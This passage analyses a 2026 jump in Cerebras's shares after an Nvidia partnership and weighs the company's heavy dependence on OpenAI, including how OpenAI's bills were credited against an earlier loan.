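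Cerebras's shares jumped, but reports of the gain differ because the price fluctuated during the day. BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) carried a Reuters report that put it at about 26 percent. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) collected figures from 19 percent to nearly 27 percent, the highest at a price of $126.11. Nvidia's shares rose only about 3 percent, so the jump was specific to Cerebras rather than part of a rally in chip shares.

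Investors were mostly responding to a change in competitive risk. In May, Brian Colello of Morningstar had named competition from Nvidia and its Groq unit as probably the greatest danger to Cerebras. Inquisitr quoted a Barron's report that the Nvidia deal turned Cerebras's biggest threat into an ally. That is a little overstated, since Nvidia still has the Groq technology and could sell its own fast inference. The partnership has added nothing to the backlog so far, but it could let Cerebras sell to companies that already own Nvidia machines without asking them to replace anything. If enough of them bought, it would broaden the customer base more than any single contract would.

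By the end of that week, attention had returned to OpenAI. Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*, wrote on 5 December that the OpenAI relationship was moving the shares more than any partnership announced that month. This is a secondary account, and weaker evidence of what moved the price than the company announcements. Worry about OpenAI's spending is understandable, because about three quarters of the backlog depends on OpenAI being able and willing to pay.

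According to its accounts, Cerebras credited $86.3 million of OpenAI's bills in the first half of 2026 against the loan OpenAI had made to it in January. That was probably at least as much as the revenue it earned from OpenAI in that period, so OpenAI was in effect paying with money it had already handed over. At the end of June, $918.2 million of the loan remained, and Cerebras appeared to expect to repay most of it in the same way by mid-2027. If OpenAI ran short of cash, Cerebras's cash receipts might therefore not fall until the second half of 2027.

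By then Cerebras will have built far more capacity for OpenAI and signed long leases to house it. Strong quarterly revenue before that date shows that Cerebras can deliver and that OpenAI wants the service, but it does not yet show that OpenAI can pay for all 750 megawatts.
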